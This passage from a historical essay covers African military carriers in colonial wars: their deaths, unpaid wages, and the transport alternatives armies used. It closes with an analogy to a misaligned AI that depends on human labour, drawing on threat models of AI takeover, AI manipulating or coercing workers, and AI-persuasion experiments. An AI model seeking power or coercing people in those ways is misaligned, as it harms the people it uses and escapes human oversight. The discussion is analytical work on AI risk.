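If the rates in Watkins's chart are annual, about 18,200 carriers died in 1917, or about a fifth of the Corps's average strength in the field of roughly 90,000. Between December 1917 and April 1919, Watkins's tables give an average death rate of 0.33% a month, or about 4% a year. These figures may leave out influenza, but his chart shows a similarly low death rate from causes other than influenza in November 1918.

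This fall in the death rate is the best evidence that many of the earlier deaths were preventable. Carriers in 1918 still walked long distances through tropical country with loads on their heads, but far fewer of them died of the usual diseases than in the earlier period, when a fifth of the workforce died in a year.

Better food probably accounts for part of the improvement, because carriers had received the soldiers' ration scale in mid-1917. But other things changed at about the same time. The mass levy ended in August 1917, so the army took in fewer unfit people. Watkins blamed the worst deaths of 1917 on campaigning in the rainy season, too few doctors and supply lines that were too long. Some of the weakest carriers had also died or gone home by 1918, which left a healthier force.

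Commanders could have prevented some of these deaths without any new medicine. They could have halted offensives during the rains, moved the bases south earlier or rejected more unfit recruits. Each choice would have slowed the campaign or reduced the number of carriers. Other improvements, such as fixed rations, food that cooked quickly and cleaner camps, would have hindered the campaign less. They might even have increased how much the army could move, since sick carriers needed food but could not carry loads.

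The effect of shorter contracts is harder to judge. If Kenyan carriers had died at the rate of Nyasaland's first-line carriers, about 14,300 of them would have died instead of the estimated 30,600. But with shorter contracts the army would have needed more recruits to do the same work, and by 1917 it could not find enough fit people. Shorter service would have saved lives overall only if carriers became more likely to die the longer they served. Exhaustion and poor food make that likely, but there are no surviving month-by-month figures for individual carriers to confirm it.

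### Unclaimed pay

Some families did receive a dead carrier's wages. In 1969 two former carriers from Machakos in Kenya told Hodges about a man named Kyethe. One of them had told Kyethe's wife that he was dead, but she had not believed it. She went in tears to a meeting that officials had called for the relatives of missing men. There she learned that he had died of dysentery, and she received his money.

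Relatives of the missing received no such payment. Survivors also lost money if they still held one-rupee notes when the government cancelled them. Pallaver's detailed account dates the cancellation to February 1921 rather than 1920.

The Colonial Office argued for years that Britain should hand over the unclaimed wages, but the War Office and the Treasury resisted. In July 1931 a minister told the Commons that everyone who could prove a claim had been paid, and that no money from the account was "held in suspense", according to Hansard (1931).

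The Kenya Land Commission, which investigated African claims to land, wrote in its 1934 report that the tribes of Kenya had suffered "a grievous loss of men" and should receive what those men had earned. It wanted the money spent on improvements to the African reserves, such as water supplies, fencing and protection against soil erosion. In November 1934 the colonial secretary, Sir Philip Cunliffe-Lister, pointed out that the Commission had not recommended compensation for the carriers who had died or disappeared (Hansard, 1934).

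The government finally asked Parliament for £50,000 in March 1935. Hansard (1935) gives the unclaimed balance as £49,000. Ministers called the payment a voluntary grant, so they did not have to admit that Britain owed it to anyone. They also planned to spend it differently than the Commission had proposed. About £17,000 to £18,000 would buy land for the reserves, and £14,000 would go on compensation, some of it for land that the government had wrongly taken in 1912. Another £4,000 to £5,000 would pay for surveyors, and £7,000 would cover the Commission's own costs.

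Sir Robert Hamilton, a member of Parliament, objected that the carriers' money should not pay for the government's past mistakes or for its Commission. Cunliffe-Lister replied that he could not treat it as the carriers' money. Later that month another member asked whether the dead men's dependants would now receive compensation. Cunliffe-Lister said no, because identifying them had been impracticable in 1920 and was "clearly impossible now", according to Hansard (1935).

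### The search for names

The Imperial War Graves Commission, founded in 1917, promised equal treatment for all the empire's war dead. In East Africa it commemorated most of the African dead without names, on memorials in Nairobi, Mombasa and Dar es Salaam. When it asked for lists of the dead in 1927, the Colonial Office replied that it had only the names of Europeans and did not think any lists of African casualties existed.

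Until recently the Commission, now the Commonwealth War Graves Commission, commemorated only 25 members of the Military Labour Corps by name, 23 of them British officers. Its researchers have since found the names of more than 9,000 Africans who died in the campaign, including the 3,422 carriers. Soldiers' names are easier to recover because the Kenya Defence Forces still hold service files of the King's African Rifles, possibly more than 200,000 of them. Hay and Burke planned to publish a database of causes of death in autumn 2026.

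The Colonial Office was wrong about the lists. The Corps's statistical section had printed at least 38 of them, with causes and places of death, and sent them to officials across East Africa so that families could claim their money. Researchers have found three, all in the Kenya National Archives. Together they list 273 carriers who died between September 1914 and November 1915.

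## How far did conquest depend on carriers?

Historians who write that European armies depended on carriers can mean that the armies could not move without carriers of any kind, that they needed Africans from the region and could not have used imported workers instead, or that carriers help explain why the Europeans won. Campaigns that used animals, railways or boats show whether an army could move without carriers. They are much weaker evidence about why the Europeans won, because African armies also had to carry their food and powder.

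### Pack animals in Ethiopia, 1868

In 1867 the British government decided to send an army from India to free the Europeans whom Emperor Theodore of Ethiopia was holding at Magdala, a mountain fortress about 400 miles from the Red Sea. As Miller explains in *The Expedition to Abyssinia, 1867–1868* (2021), the commander, Sir Robert Napier, treated the campaign as a series of engineering problems.

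Animals carried most of the army's supplies. The National Army Museum counts 13,000 soldiers and 40,000 animals, including 44 elephants trained to pull the heavy guns. FIBIS's *Abyssinian Campaign* lists 11,155 mules, 7,365 camels, 6,922 pack bullocks, about 3,400 other animals and 650 carts in the transport train. According to Military History Matters, the army built two jetties at the coast, each 300 metres long, and about 10 kilometres of railway. The railway saved only half a day's march. Beyond the railway, Napier could use animals because his route climbed quickly into highlands that had no tsetse.

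The animals still needed handlers, and an official report in The London Gazette gives one man to every three mules or camels. The Highland Train, which worked the last 300 miles to Magdala, had an authorised strength of 8,000 mules and about 3,200 muleteers, sergeants, farriers and other staff. If a mule carried 150 lb, one man with three mules moved as much as seven or eight carriers.

Without grazing, however, a mule could not go much farther than a man. The British officer Charles Callwell gave a rough rule in his manual *Small Wars* (first published in 1896; 1906 text on ibiblio) that a transport animal could carry its own food for a month at most, with nothing left for the return journey. A carrier would last 24 days on a full load of food. Grass along the road therefore extended the range of Napier's mules, as village markets extended the range of carriers.

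There was not always enough animal transport. Mules had landed by the hundred without equipment, at a base short of water and forage, and The London Gazette describes the loss of an "immense number" of them. In the highlands, hard work at altitude, poor grass and bad saddles caused more sickness. On 1 May 1868 a quarter of the Highland Train's 7,690 animals were sick. Since the beginning of March the train had lost or sent away about 2,000, more than a third of the number it started with. According to the report in The London Gazette, it grew only because officers bought 2,720 animals in the highlands and brought others up from the coast.

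Napier's soldiers stormed Magdala in April 1868, about eight months after the government decided on the expedition. The expedition cost around £9 million, although Parliament had first voted £2 million. The Asante war of 1873–74 cost less than £1 million. Napier had a much larger army and went nearly three times as far, so the difference was not all due to the choice of transport. Animals made his expedition possible, but only because the government was willing to buy tens of thousands of them, in places as far apart as Spain and Persia, and to lose a great many.

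### The railway to the Sudan, 1896–98

Between 1896 and 1898 Sir Herbert Kitchener led an Egyptian and British army up the Nile against the Mahdist state, which the Khalifa ruled from Omdurman, opposite Khartoum. According to Winston Churchill's *The River War*, by the summer of 1896 the army had about 9,000 men in the desert south of Wadi Halfa, and camels could no longer carry enough food for them except over very short distances. From then on Kitchener could advance only along a railway or a navigable stretch of river.

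His engineers first built a line around the rapids to Kosheh, 108 miles from Wadi Halfa. They then cut off a great bend in the Nile with a second line, which ran 230 miles across open desert from Wadi Halfa to Abu Hamed. Forty miles of it already existed when work began in earnest on 8 May 1897, and the rails reached Abu Hamed on 1 November. About 2,500 people lived in a camp at the end of the track. One train a day brought them rails and sleepers, and another brought food and water. The engineers estimated that water for the locomotives would eventually take up a third of each material train's capacity, but two wells, found by luck, eased the problem.

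Carriers could not have supplied the army up the river. According to Churchill, it ate 20 tons of flour a day for more than a year. Abu Hamed is about nineteen stages from Wadi Halfa, and a simple relay would need some 76,000 carriers to deliver that much flour if they ate from their loads. They would also need water, which weighs ten pounds a gallon. If each carrier took a gallon a day from the loads as well, less than one pound in 25,000 would arrive.

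The army still needed labour despite the railway. Construction began with a Railway Battalion of 800 men, including released Mahdist prisoners, and the army enlisted 1,500 more for the desert line. Soldiers built embankments. At the second cataract, 2,000 men on ropes took an hour and a half to pull each steamer through the narrowest passage. A cholera outbreak in 1896 killed 919 people on the expedition, 640 of them followers.

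The railway also took a long time to build and accounted for about half of the war's cost of roughly £2.4 million. In August 1896 a storm washed away more than twelve miles of track just as the advance was starting. An earlier attempt had failed. According to Grace's Guide, a contractor built 20 miles of line inland from Suakin, on the Red Sea, before the project ended in 1885. Kitchener's line reached Khartoum only on the last day of 1899, more than a year after the battle of Omdurman, so troops covered the final stretch of the campaign by boat and on foot.

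Marchand's French party, which had relied on carriers and paddlers, reached Fashoda in July 1898, two months before Kitchener took Omdurman. But Marchand had only about 150 soldiers. Kitchener came up the river in September with gunboats and a far stronger force, and the French government ordered Marchand to leave. Carriers could get a small garrison to the upper Nile, but they could not have fed an army there.

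### Steamers on the Niger

In January 1897 the Royal Niger Company, which governed the lower Niger under a British charter, sent its troops against the emirate of Nupe. Steamers could bring men and stores to Lokoja, about 340 miles from the sea. If carriers had taken the food that far in a simple relay, eating from their loads, less than a tenth of it would have arrived.

The soldiers still had to march from the river to the towns they meant to attack. According to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the expedition had 900 carriers as well as its steamers. Its commander, Major Arnold, listed 513 African soldiers in The London Gazette, so there were about 1.75 carriers for each of them, slightly more than in the columns that went to Kano and Sokoto six years later. The Manawatu Herald's *The Niger* reported that the column marched 200 miles in single file in 17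 days, which is just under 12 miles a day.

Ammunition was a fairly small part of this transport. The reserve was 120 rounds for each rifle and 24,000 for the five Maxim machine guns. At about a tenth of a pound per cartridge, it came to some 140 loads before packing, or less than a sixth of what 900 people could carry. The larger guns were harder to transport. On the way to Bida, the capital of Nupe, the expedition had to move a heavy steel canoe overland through forest and ravines to get the guns across a creek.

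Callwell noticed a similar change in Dahomey once Dodds left the river. Steamers shortened the carriers' march in both campaigns, but the armies still needed carriers.

### Ox-wagons and the limit of the tsetse belt

In much of southern Africa armies could use wagons, because tsetse was absent or confined to the lowlands. For the invasion of Zululand in January 1879, Lord Chelmsford collected almost 1,000 wagons and about 10,000 oxen. On rough ground a wagon carried 3,000 to 4,000 lb, the load of 50 to 65 carriers, and needed sixteen or more oxen and two or three people to manage them.

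Wagons were slow. Oxen needed hours every day to graze and rest, and ten miles was a good day's march. After Chelmsford's main column crossed into Zululand in the rains, it took more than a week to move about ten miles to Isandlwana, because soldiers had to repair the track before the wagons could pass. Cattle disease could also stop ox transport very quickly. In 1896 rinderpest killed most of the oxen on the road to Bulawayo, in what is now Zimbabwe, just as the Ndebele rose against the British South Africa Company. The British had to bring up mules at great expense.

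Farther north, tsetse flies made ox transport hopeless. Early in the First World War, the authorities in Northern Rhodesia sent 30 wagons with 100 tons of stores from the railway towards Abercorn, on the German border. Yorke reports that all 600 oxen died. Wallace, the territory's administrator, then worked out how many carriers it would take to deliver one ton of supplies a day if each carried 60 lb, walked 15 miles a day and ate 2.5 lb of food a day.

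| Distance from the railway | Carriers needed if they find food on the road | Carriers needed if they carry their food |
|---|---|---|
| 150 miles | 750 | 1,800 |
| 300 miles | 1,500 | 7,150 |
| 450 miles | 2,250 | 23,300 |
| 600 miles | 3,000 | 71,000 |

The last figure is so high partly because Wallace assumed that carriers walked five days between depots. Even with a depot at every stage and full loads throughout, 600 miles would require about 28,000 carriers, which was still far too many for one ton a day.

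Motor vehicles reduced the number of people needed to move supplies, but they depended on a road that the rains could close. According to Yorke, it took 26 cars to deliver 2,000 lb a day to the depot at Kasama, about 450 miles from the railway. By Wallace's figures, the same deliveries would have taken about 2,000 carriers if they found food on the way, or more than 20,000 if they did not. Wallace still considered the road only a "safeguard against failure", because carrying goods along it cost £70 or £80 a ton over the whole distance.

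At the usual wage of 10 shillings a month, 3,000 carriers would have cost about £50 for each ton that reached the border. If they had carried their own food, wages alone would have come to nearly £1,200 a ton. Carriers were therefore cheaper than cars only as long as people along the route could feed them.

Canoes saved less labour than one might expect. Yorke gives loads of 120 to 300 lb per canoe. With six paddlers, that is 20 to 50 lb each, no more than a carrier could manage on land. The greater advantage may have been that crews could find food on the way.

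### Could anyone else have carried the loads?

Many carriers came from outside the country they crossed. The coastal people who carried for the British in Asante were strangers to the forest interior, and in 1903 officers looked for carriers as far away as the Benue. Armies could do without people from the villages beside the road if they could recruit elsewhere in the region.

Bringing an entire workforce from overseas would have been much harder. Napier brought muleteers from the Punjab, but each handled up to three animals, whereas a carrier brought from overseas would still carry only 50 or 60 lb. To replace the 14,876 carriers of the Kumasi expedition of 1895–96, the British would have had to ship in almost nine times as many people as they had soldiers. They would also have had to feed these newcomers, who could not have relied on local markets to the same extent. The government had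 only ten weeks between its decision and the capture of Kumasi.

Britain could import labour on that scale if it was willing to wait. Between 1896 and 1901, about 32,000 Indian workers came to build the Uganda Railway from Mombasa to Lake Victoria. Around 2,500 of them died, and the line cost more than £5 million. That was reasonable for a permanent railway, but few governments would have spent that much on a punitive expedition. The high death rates among carriers shipped to East Africa in the First World War were another reason for caution.

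Soldiers could carry supplies in an emergency, as the West India Regiments did in 1873–74, but there were never enough of them to replace the carriers. If all of the roughly 1,680 soldiers on the Kumasi expedition had carried loads instead of rifles, they would have replaced about one carrier in nine.

Boats made better use of soldiers' labour. On the Nile expedition of 1884–85, which set out to rescue General Gordon from Khartoum, troops rowed themselves upriver with 100 days' food. Callwell explains that this was not enough because a third of the biscuit was bad and low water slowed the boats. A second force went ahead across the desert on camels but took 21 days to cover 150 miles, because the camels had to go back for more food. Khartoum fell before the rescuers arrived.

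Commanders could also send fewer people. Callwell believed that supply forced them to cut their armies to the smallest size that was safe, and sometimes below what the campaign needed. A smaller army needs fewer carriers, but in a simple relay the number of carriers per soldier stays the same. That ratio falls only if each soldier consumes less or brings less with him. Replacing European troops with African ones lowered it, as in the Nigerian columns.

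Commanders could also leave things behind for a few days. On the march to Benin City in 1897, Admiral Rawson expected to find water twelve miles from the city, but the wells were dry. According to Callwell, he pushed on with a flying column and three days' water. This worked because the end of the march was close, but it would not have supplied a garrison.

Armies could have managed with far fewer local carriers than they often used, especially if European officers had given up some of their comforts. But to replace carriers entirely in tsetse country away from rivers, armies would have had to wait years for a railway or a usable road. Governments that wanted to take a town before the rains, or before a rival reached it, could not wait that long.

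### How African armies moved their supplies

Callwell thought Europe's opponents were largely free of these difficulties. In another chapter on ibiblio, he wrote that they "depend on no base and have no fixed system of supply" and carried what they needed. This is a poor description of the larger African states, though it may fit a raiding party.

Zulu armies travelled with boys who carried sleeping mats and food and drove cattle for meat. Some 20,000 Zulu soldiers covered about 50 miles in five days to reach Isandlwana, then destroyed most of the British force camped there. Such an army could move faster than Chelmsford's wagons, but it could not stay in the field for long, and many of its men went home after a battle.

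Samori Touré, who fought the French in West Africa for most of the period from 1882 to 1898, required villages to grow food for his army. In the 1890s he moved much of his state eastward and stripped the land behind him, so the pursuing French found little to eat. But his own people were starving in the hills near Liberia when the French captured him in 1898.

The Ethiopian army at Adwa in March 1896 is an even clearer case. Emperor Menelik had brought perhaps 100,000 people hundreds of miles north, with mules, servants and large numbers of women who carried and cooked. The Italians had a supply line from the port of Massawa but too few animals to keep it working properly. Both armies had nearly run out of food. Under pressure from Rome, the Italian commander attacked rather than retreat to his stores, and the Ethiopians routed his army.

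If both sides used carriers, carriers alone cannot explain why one side usually won. At Omdurman the Mahdists fought beside their own capital and had almost no supply line. Nearly 11,000 of them died, compared with fewer than 50 on the other side. Machine guns, artillery and modern rifles explain that difference much better than transport does.

Transport still affected the balance, because those guns had to reach the battlefield. A European army could draw food, cartridges and fresh soldiers from overseas as long as somebody carried the supplies inland. An African ruler who lost his harvest or his gunpowder often found it much harder to replace. In Asante in 1874, the defenders had the shorter supply line, but the British could keep bringing in supplies by ship. Carriers let the British use this advantage, which depended on ships, factories and money from elsewhere. Pesek's argument about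 the First World War is similarly limited, since it explains why the Germans in East Africa held out so long rather than why they were losing.

### What historians have argued

Callwell most influenced the idea that supply was the main difficulty of colonial war. His book became an official British Army textbook, with revised editions in 1899 and 1906, according to GWonline's *Small Wars*. He called such wars campaigns against nature, by which he chiefly meant the problem of feeding troops.

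His best evidence is a pair of Russian campaigns east of the Caspian Sea. In 1879 General Lomakin brought his whole army to the coast before he had any depots inland, and the soldiers ate the stores as fast as ships could land them. Only 1,400 of his more than 16,000 men could take part in the campaign's one battle, which he lost. The following year General Skobelev kept most of his troops away while he spent months filling forward depots, and he won. Both generals fought the same enemy in the same country, so the comparison is strong, though Skobelev was also the better general.

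These examples support Callwell's view of supply, but they do not show that armies needed human carriers. The transport in his chapter is nearly all camels, mules, wagons and boats. Tim Moreman, a military historian quoted in Small Wars Journal, considers Callwell's treatment of logistics outmoded. Callwell also discusses logistics entirely from the invader's point of view, which may be why he gave so little weight to the supply systems of African and Asian states.

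Churchill went further and wrote that the Khalifa "was conquered on the railway". This is a fair summary of how the army reached Omdurman, in the Sudan. But his argument assumed that modern weapons left an enemy like the Khalifa's army little chance in flat country, and the railway decided the war only because the army it supplied was so likely to win.

Daniel Headrick argued in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that steamers, quinine and quick-firing guns reduced the expense of conquest and the number of European deaths enough for governments to attempt it. Events on the Niger support his argument well, since quinine kept crews alive and steamers took them hundreds of miles inland. The Nile gunboat *Zafir* is further evidence. Workers in London built it in eight weeks, and Churchill writes that its sections then travelled 4,000 miles and changed transport seven times without the loss of one important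 piece.

Where there was no railway, carriers also transported boats in pieces on their heads, as they did with the *Peace* on the lower Congo. Conquest was cheap partly because armies paid little or nothing for this labour. When the number of carriers rose far enough, the savings disappeared. The Africa Research Institute compares the Allies' costs in the East Africa campaign of 1914–18 with those of the Boer War, which had been Britain's most expensive conflict since the Napoleonic Wars.

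In a 1989 article on the exploitation of labour for military campaigns in British colonial Africa, David Killingray argued that British armies depended on large numbers of Africans who did not fight, above all carriers, and that officials obtained many of them by force. The best single piece of evidence for this view is probably the crisis of 1873–74, when infantry had to carry loads because the army had lost carriers. The huge numbers of carriers in the First World War also support it. The campaigns in Ethiopia and the Sudan relied less on carriers, but they still used thousands of labourers to lead mules, lay track and haul boats. The evidence therefore supports Killingray's broader point about military labour better than it would support a claim about carriers alone.

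Bruce Vandervort, in *Wars of Imperial Conquest in Africa, 1830–1914* (1998), gives weapons less weight than Headrick does. He pays more attention to the divisions among African states and to the Africans who served in European armies. All 513 ordinary soldiers in the Niger Company's expedition, for example, were African. A critic could reply that African soldiers needed carriers too, and that they would not have won so easily without Maxim guns.

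But political divisions also help explain where the carriers came from. Dodds got his porters from Dahomey's enemy Porto-Novo. Kassai, the ruler of Tigray and a rival of Theodore, let Napier's army pass through his country and buy food there. A European commander without such allies had to guard a longer road and take more of what he needed by force. Vandervort's and Killingray's explanations are compatible in this respect, because the same alliances often provided soldiers, food and carriers.

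### Dependence by region

The ratings below are judgements about how much of an army's inland transport came from carriers, and how easily the army could have used other transport. They do not measure how much carriers contributed to victory.

| Region and campaigns | Main transport | Dependence on carriers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asante, 1873–1900 | Carriers from the coast | Near total | Forest, tsetse and no useful river |
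| German East Africa, 1889–1907 | Porters on caravan paths | Near total | Animals died, and carts failed on the roads |
| Lower Congo, to 1898 | Porters around the rapids, then steamers | Near total on the path | No railway until 1898 |
| Ubangi and Chad, from 1900 | Canoes and porters | Near total between rivers | Gaps between navigable waters |
| East Africa and Northern Rhodesia, 1914–18 | Railways, ships, lorries, canoes and carriers | Near total beyond railheads and motor roads | Tsetse, rain and long distances |
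| Dahomey, 1892 | Gunboats and canoes, then porters | Partial, rising away from the river | The Ouémé led only part of the way |
| Niger and northern Nigeria, 1897–1903 | Steamers, then carriers | Partial overall, near total for marching columns | Towns lay far from the landings |
| Sahel, Voulet–Chanoine column, 1899 | Porters, horses, donkeys, mules and camels | Partial | Animals could live there, but the column had too few |
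| Madagascar, 1895 | Carts, then pack mules | Slight | No tsetse, though road-building cost many lives |
| Ethiopia, 1868 | Mules, camels and bullocks | Slight | Highlands without tsetse, and a very large budget |
| Nile Sudan, 1896–98 | Railway, boats and camels | Slight | Flat desert and a navigable river |
| Southern Africa outside the tsetse belt | Ox-wagons, later railways | Slight | Grazing and open country |

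## Is this a precedent for an AI that needs human physical work?

A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Some researchers worry that such a system could plan and persuade better than people and use those abilities to take power from them. Unless robots had improved a great deal, it would still need people to build its data centres, repair its machines, carry parts and keep the power on. The officers who marched on Kumasi were in a similar position. They had better guns than their opponents and money from overseas, but they could not move without thousands of carriers who had little reason to help them.

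The comparison is about whether needing people's physical work gives those people any power. Carriers were mostly not the reason European armies won, but the comparison does not require that they were.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described the opposite condition in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence: a "self-sufficient" AI population that could go on copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. Its robots would mine quartz, make chips from it, put up buildings and run power stations. No such system exists. In a later debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Lee agreed, though neither had an actual count.

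### What the dependence could mean

On the most hopeful reading, people could refuse to work for an AI. A writer on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI which killed the people who make its chips and run the power grid would destroy the system that sustains it. It might work out how to replace them, but it could be confident that the replacements would work only after testing its whole supply chain. Carriers sometimes had the power to refuse work, as at Mansu in 1873 and on the Loango road in 1896.

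But a need for workers protects the workforce more than it protects any one worker. British generals in East Africa needed carriers who could walk, yet about 83,000 carriers and labourers died between 1914 and 1918. The army could keep operating after a carrier died as long as it could replace him. The AI Impacts argument therefore gives much more reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone soon than to expect it to treat people well.

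Most of the carriers' history fits a more pessimistic reading, in which an employer can need people badly and still give them little say. The Kenyan pay cut of 1915 is the clearest example. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might plausibly take over the world and keep control while similarly depending on people for key physical tasks. She wrote that they might also manipulate or coerce some people into building the infrastructure the AI systems lacked.

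In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky addresses the objection that software has no body. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about them, and about AI systems in the same position. The British government directed colonial wars from thousands of miles away by letter and telegraph, so distance alone does not make conquest impossible. But the government also had officers and soldiers on the spot.

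Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, looked for precedents for AI takeover in earlier conquests. His March 2020 AI Impacts essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, is about three Iberian commanders of the early sixteenth century whose small forces overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires and captured ports around the Indian Ocean. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he was responding to a simplistic model of military takeover in which the winner has to start with more power than everyone else combined. He warned that he was not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI.

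Cortés also needed carriers, because Mexico had no pack animals before the Spanish arrived. In 1521, thousands of people from Tlaxcala carried the timbers of thirteen small warships over the mountains for the siege of the Aztec capital. Tlaxcala was an old enemy of the Aztecs and also sent soldiers. Like Dodds in Dahomey, Cortés faced a divided population that could not refuse him as a group. An AI might also find people who wanted its help against somebody else.

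AI's dependence on human workers might also be temporary. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI first to direct human workers and only later to run factories where robots build more robots. Once robots could do every physical job, including making robots, people would have no work left to withhold. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggested that AI systems could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime.

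Machines replaced carriers more slowly. Labourers spent eight years building the railway that replaced most of the porters around the Congo rapids. An AI without capable robots would also need people to build its first robot factories. People would have the most power to refuse before those factories were finished. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, has proposed banning humanoid robots, partly so that computers still need people to maintain them.

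The comparison with African carriers does not come from these writers. Cotra and Lee do not mention carriers, nor do Davidson and Hadshar in the body of their note.

### How long robots might take

Cotra and Lee disagree most about timing. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10%. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

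Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which Cotra concedes are not very useful yet. She suspects the main problem is their control software. Lee puts more weight on the hardware. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, which is difficult for robots. He also doubts that robots will soon be as durable as people. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Neither Cotra nor Lee builds robots for a living, and their debate is more useful for understanding the points in dispute than for learning what the newest machines can do.

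The time it takes to build enough robots depends heavily on how fast production grows. Suppose factories start by making 10,000 humanoid robots a year and none wears out. If output doubles every year, it takes about ten years to reach ten million robots, the low end of Cotra's guess for how many people AI needs now. If output doubles only every six years, it takes about 42 years. Davidson and Hadshar say the world's stock of robots of all kinds took six years to double most recently. The two results are fairly close to Cotra's and Lee's central forecasts. Durability could matter just as much. If each robot lasted only a week, a factory making 10,000 a year would keep about 190 at work. Generals in East Africa had a milder form of the same problem, and asked every month for new carriers to replace one in twelve.

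The need for people might also shrink long before it disappeared. Cotra asked Lee to imagine millions of robots and only a thousand unskilled people sustaining an AI population, with the people wearing cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. Lee thought it would take far more than a thousand, because robots might do 99% of a job but someone would have to be there for the rest, and the jobs are scattered. If part of the economy needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He accepted that AI could direct a society of willing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, and said he hoped people would not put up with it.

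The carriers' history is not reassuring about whether an AI's need for human workers would protect people. Many carriers put up with harsh treatment because chiefs, taxes and soldiers left them no safe alternative. Smaller groups are also easier to coerce. The Belgians assigned more than 1,200 soldiers to guard carriers and still lost many of the carriers, but an AI that needed only a few hundred people would need far fewer guards. Cotra argues that once an AI takeover requires only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. An AI's need for workers could therefore stop offering much protection well before that need ended.

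In the stage when AI directs human workers, Davidson and Hadshar imagine people wearing phones or other sensors while an AI watches and advises them on every step. They estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive and that better organisation would make firms three times as productive. People moving from office work to manual work would double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gains gives a twelvefold increase, which they round down to tenfold.

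Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and the figure is speculative. They assume that instructions can make an average worker nearly as productive as the best, but strength, health and experience may explain much of the gap. German officials in East Africa also tried to raise output with timetables and drill, and some porters collapsed under the strain. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that higher productivity could come with a loss of freedom.

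Some manual workers are already helping train the machines that might replace them. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) reports that a staffing app best known for supplying line cooks now pays people to wear a camera while they do chores. Robotics companies buy the footage because robots cannot learn hand movements from what is online.

### People whom software hires

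In February 2026 a software engineer, Alexander Liteplo, launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs away from the computer. An agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. People list their skills, location and rates, and agents can search the listings or post jobs through a software interface. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described early jobs such as collecting a parcel, or holding up a sign in public for $100, and called the site "probably just a gimmick".

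The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that RentAHuman had more than 81,000 registered workers shortly after its launch, compared with about 80 active agents. RentAHuman has since claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its home page.

Two studies looked at the jobs instead. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the listings public on 20 February. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected those public on 31 May and removed advertisements and other posts with no task to do.

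| | Mehta and Deshkumar, February | YeckehZaare, May |
|---|---|---|
| Listings studied | 303 | 779 |
| Labelled as posted by a human | 300 | 676 |
| Labelled as posted by an agent or bot | 0 | 72 |
| Other label | 3 | 31 |
| Posted through a software interface | 99 | Not recorded |

The labels don't reliably show who was hiring. In February, all 99 listings that came through a software interface were labeled "human". But people can use these interfaces too, so independent agents did not necessarily post the 99 listings. Mehta and Deshkumar found an account called "Cursor Agent" that posted pieces of a larger job, and they could not rule out that a person was running it.

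One of the site's better-known jobs had a human employer. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) describes someone who was paid $70 to stand in the centre of Budapest for two hours with a sign saying an AI had hired them. Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, had arranged the job to see how the site worked.

Employers in Mehta and Deshkumar's study had plenty of willing applicants, whereas Kemball had found the Niger valley almost empty of carriers in 1903. The study's 303 listings drew 50,953 applications, an average of 168 each, though half of the listings had 29 or fewer. The median pay was $25 a worker. Employers had filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places on offer. Mehta and Deshkumar in one place give 295 as the number of listings filled, but this contradicts their count of listings still open.

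Even so, this market is for errands, and there is no sign yet of software assembling the large, lasting workforces that run power grids or chip factories. Just under half of the listings in YeckehZaare's study asked for physical action, and requesters had already cancelled more than half of all listings. Two rival sites were almost empty.

The listings do show how an absent employer can supervise. In May, employers asked for a photograph as proof of the work in 289 of the 779 listings, and for proof of the worker's identity in 241. The signed waybills of the Kumasi expedition served a similar purpose. Workers on RentAHuman have less protection against an employer who does not pay. Mehta and Deshkumar report that one of them did a small job as a test and sent in the proof, but the employer never accepted it or paid.

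### Can AI persuade people to work for it?

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again.

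The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Other research reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also found that AI can be more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade.

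Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The slower version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were roughly as persuasive as true ones, which matters if an AI aims to mislead people about whom they are working for.

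The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

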